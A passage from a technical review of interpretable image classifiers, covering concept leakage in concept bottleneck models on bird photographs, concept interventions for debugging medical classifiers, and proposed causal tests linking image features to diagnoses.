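A positive difference is a sign of leakage, for the same reason as in the previous section's knee X-ray test, which used one concept at a time.

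The most thorough application so far is again to birds. It uses CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 species, in which people labelled each photograph for features such as beak shape and wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on these labels alone, limited to the 112 concepts that most researchers use, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the concept scores of different models.

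| Model | Its own accuracy (%) | Probe on scores (%) | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Restricted model | – | 25.2 | 21.8 |

The formula above gives leakage of about 20 percentage points for the concept bottleneck model and 15 for the concept embedding model. The concept embedding model, like HyperCBM, represents each concept with a pair of vectors as well as a score. Its own accuracy is another 15 points higher than its scores can support, and a probe on its vectors recovered the difference. The scores a user would see were therefore missing much of what determined its predictions.

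Rounding the scores removed nearly all the leakage from the concept embedding model but only a quarter of it from the concept bottleneck model. A pattern of yes-or-no answers can still identify a species if the answers are wrong in a consistent way.

The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, so the labels contain mistakes, and because a model might detect legitimate gradations that yes-or-no labels leave out. Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the middle of a plausible range. They also accept that some leakage can be harmless when the list of concepts is incomplete. Researchers still have to measure the leakage before they attribute a model's accuracy to the named concepts.

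The restricted model in the table calculates each score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. To find where the extra information comes from, the researchers varied the patch size, this time giving every image of a species the same concept labels. Probes identified 72% of birds when the scores were based on the whole image, 43% when they were based on 33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%, so the smallest patches had lost evidence for the concepts too. Training the 33-pixel model to predict species and concepts together raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

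A score based on a small patch can still come from the wrong patch. When all images of a species had the same labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head identifies the species well, so the model had apparently learned to infer the body's features from it. When each photograph was labeled separately, scores for body concepts peaked near the body 46% of the time.

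Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and recomputed the output of the concept embedding model. On average, the concept score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The blurring itself may have caused some of these changes, but the result suggests that a prediction can depend on a body part without depending on the concept score for that part.

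### Two medical tests

De Santis and colleagues show a skin lesion that their model misdiagnosed as basal cell carcinoma after giving a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that score to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, turned such interventions into a method for debugging medical classifiers. They mapped the features of an existing image network into the space of BioMedCLIP, a medical image-text model, and built a concept bottleneck on top. The bottleneck had 34 concepts from clinical records for ovarian ultrasound, such as ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and papillary projections (small growths on the wall of a cyst), and 10 concepts from radiology reports for chest X-rays.

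When the model makes a mistake, the method ranks the concepts by how much a small change in each would affect the score for the correct diagnosis. It sets the top concept to 0 or 1, then tries every combination of these values for the top two, and keeps adding concepts in rank order until the prediction becomes correct or it reaches a limit. It then retrains the final classifier on the altered concept scores, paired with the correct diagnoses.

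| Test images | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | AUC before (%) | AUC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian ultrasound, similar to training data | 85.0 | 85.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Ovarian ultrasound, different from training data | 74.0 | 75.3 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 57.0 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |

The gains are small. On the second ultrasound set, which has 644 samples, an increase of 1.3 points is about eight more correct diagnoses. Thapa and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so these improvements could be due to chance. The original ultrasound model, which had no concept bottleneck, was 89.0% accurate on the first set and 73.0% on the second.

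The paper also says that the interventions separate causal concepts from spurious ones, because changing a causal concept reverses the prediction. But this reversal depends only on the final classifier. Suppose the correct diagnosis is 1.2 points behind, and "papillary projections" has a weight of 2 towards it and a score of 0.2. Raising the score to 1 adds $2\times0.8=1.6$ points and reverses the prediction. This calculation doesn't use the image, and the result would be the same if the concept had a different name. With a linear final classifier, the ranking just puts the concepts with the largest weights first.

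The altered scores may not describe the patient accurately. The search accepts any values that produce the right diagnosis, so it could mark ascites as present in a patient who has none, and the final classifier would then learn from a false description. Clinical experts reviewed the ultrasound interventions and may have caught some of these cases.

A more informative intervention is to replace the score with an expert's label for that scan. If each score measures the feature it is named for, correct labels should usually improve the diagnosis. If the score also carries other information, a problem called leakage, a correct label can make the diagnosis worse because the final classifier has learned to treat the score as evidence of something else. Saralajew and colleagues make this point about a "curved beak" score that actually tracks the species.

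In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested the other link, from the image to the concept score. They used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions of it with different regions blacked out. Two models then assessed the concepts in every version: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed set of questions.

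Mollapour and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence a mask affected and how much the concept's score changed. The table gives the average across the four datasets, calculated from their results, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.52 (0.41–0.62) | 0.28 (0.18–0.45) |
| Blood vessels | 0.36 (0.13–0.50) | 0.62 (0.58–0.71) |
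| Optic disc | 0.40 (0.31–0.49) | 0.28 (0.17–0.38) |

Faithfulness varied by concept, and the two models were most faithful on different concepts. Qwen2.5-VL's correlation for blood vessels was statistically significant in all four datasets. MedSAM's correlations were significant in only three of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset. Evidence that a model measures one descriptor properly is therefore little help in judging whether it measures another properly.

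The high correlation for blood vessels may be partly an effect of mask size. Vessels run through most of the retina, so a mask that covers more vessels usually covers more of the image. A model that became less confident whenever more of the image was blacked out could also produce a positive correlation. Comparing masks of equal area that cover different amounts of vessel would control for mask size.

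ConceptSMILE doesn't test a diagnosis, so even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show whether any classifier used the concept. "Beyond Explanation" does test one, but its interventions never change the image.

### Following the effect from image to diagnosis

Testing the two links separately can still mislead, because a score that responds weakly to spicules may respond much more strongly to density.

In a better test, the researcher removes the spicules from the image with an editing tool and recomputes all the scores and the diagnosis, then repeats the calculation with the "spiculated margin" score held at its original value. The table applies this test to the worked example from the beginning, with invented scores for the edited image. The lead is the malignant class score minus the benign class score.

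| Image | Spiculated margin | Circumscribed margin | Malignant lead | Malignant probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.04 | 1.10 | 2.91 | 95% |
| Spicules removed | 2.04 | 1.90 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Spicules removed, first score held | 3.04 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 85% |

Removing the spicules reduces the malignant lead by 2.70 points. With the "spiculated margin" score held constant, the lead still falls by 1.20 points, because the smoother edge resembles the "circumscribed margin" prototype. The remaining 1.50 points, a little over half of the effect, depend on the "spiculated margin" prototype. If holding its score constant had barely changed the drop in the lead, the network would be using spicules through other prototypes, as the bird model used body parts without using the scores named after them.

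A claim that the classifier uses spiculated margins through this prototype would be well supported if all of the following were true:

- Removing spicules lowers the malignant lead much more than redrawing them does, and adding spicules to smooth masses raises it.
- Holding the prototype score constant removes a large part of that effect.
- Changing the density or shape of the mass, with the spicules left in place, has little effect on the prototype score.
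- Among masses that radiologists have given the same margin label, the prototype score says little about whether the mass is malignant. Otherwise it probably carries information beyond the margin.
- Random prototypes rarely pass the same tests. To check this, the researcher replaces the learned prototypes with random vectors, retrains the final layer, and names the new prototypes with the same procedure.
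- The results hold for new training runs and for images from other hospitals.

The fourth condition needs care because spicules vary. A mass with long, dense spicules may be more likely to be malignant than one with a few faint lines, so a good prototype could reasonably score it higher. Asking radiologists to rate spiculation on a scale, as they did for the lung nodules in LIDC-IDRI, would allow a fairer comparison than a yes-or-no label.

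The parts of the random-prototype test that need no edited images are a sensible place to start. They require little computing because the image network stays the same and only the final layer needs retraining. If random prototypes receive clinical names as readily as the learned ones, and switching them off changes the diagnosis just as much, those results can't support the learned prototypes' names. The researcher can find this out before paying anyone to edit images.
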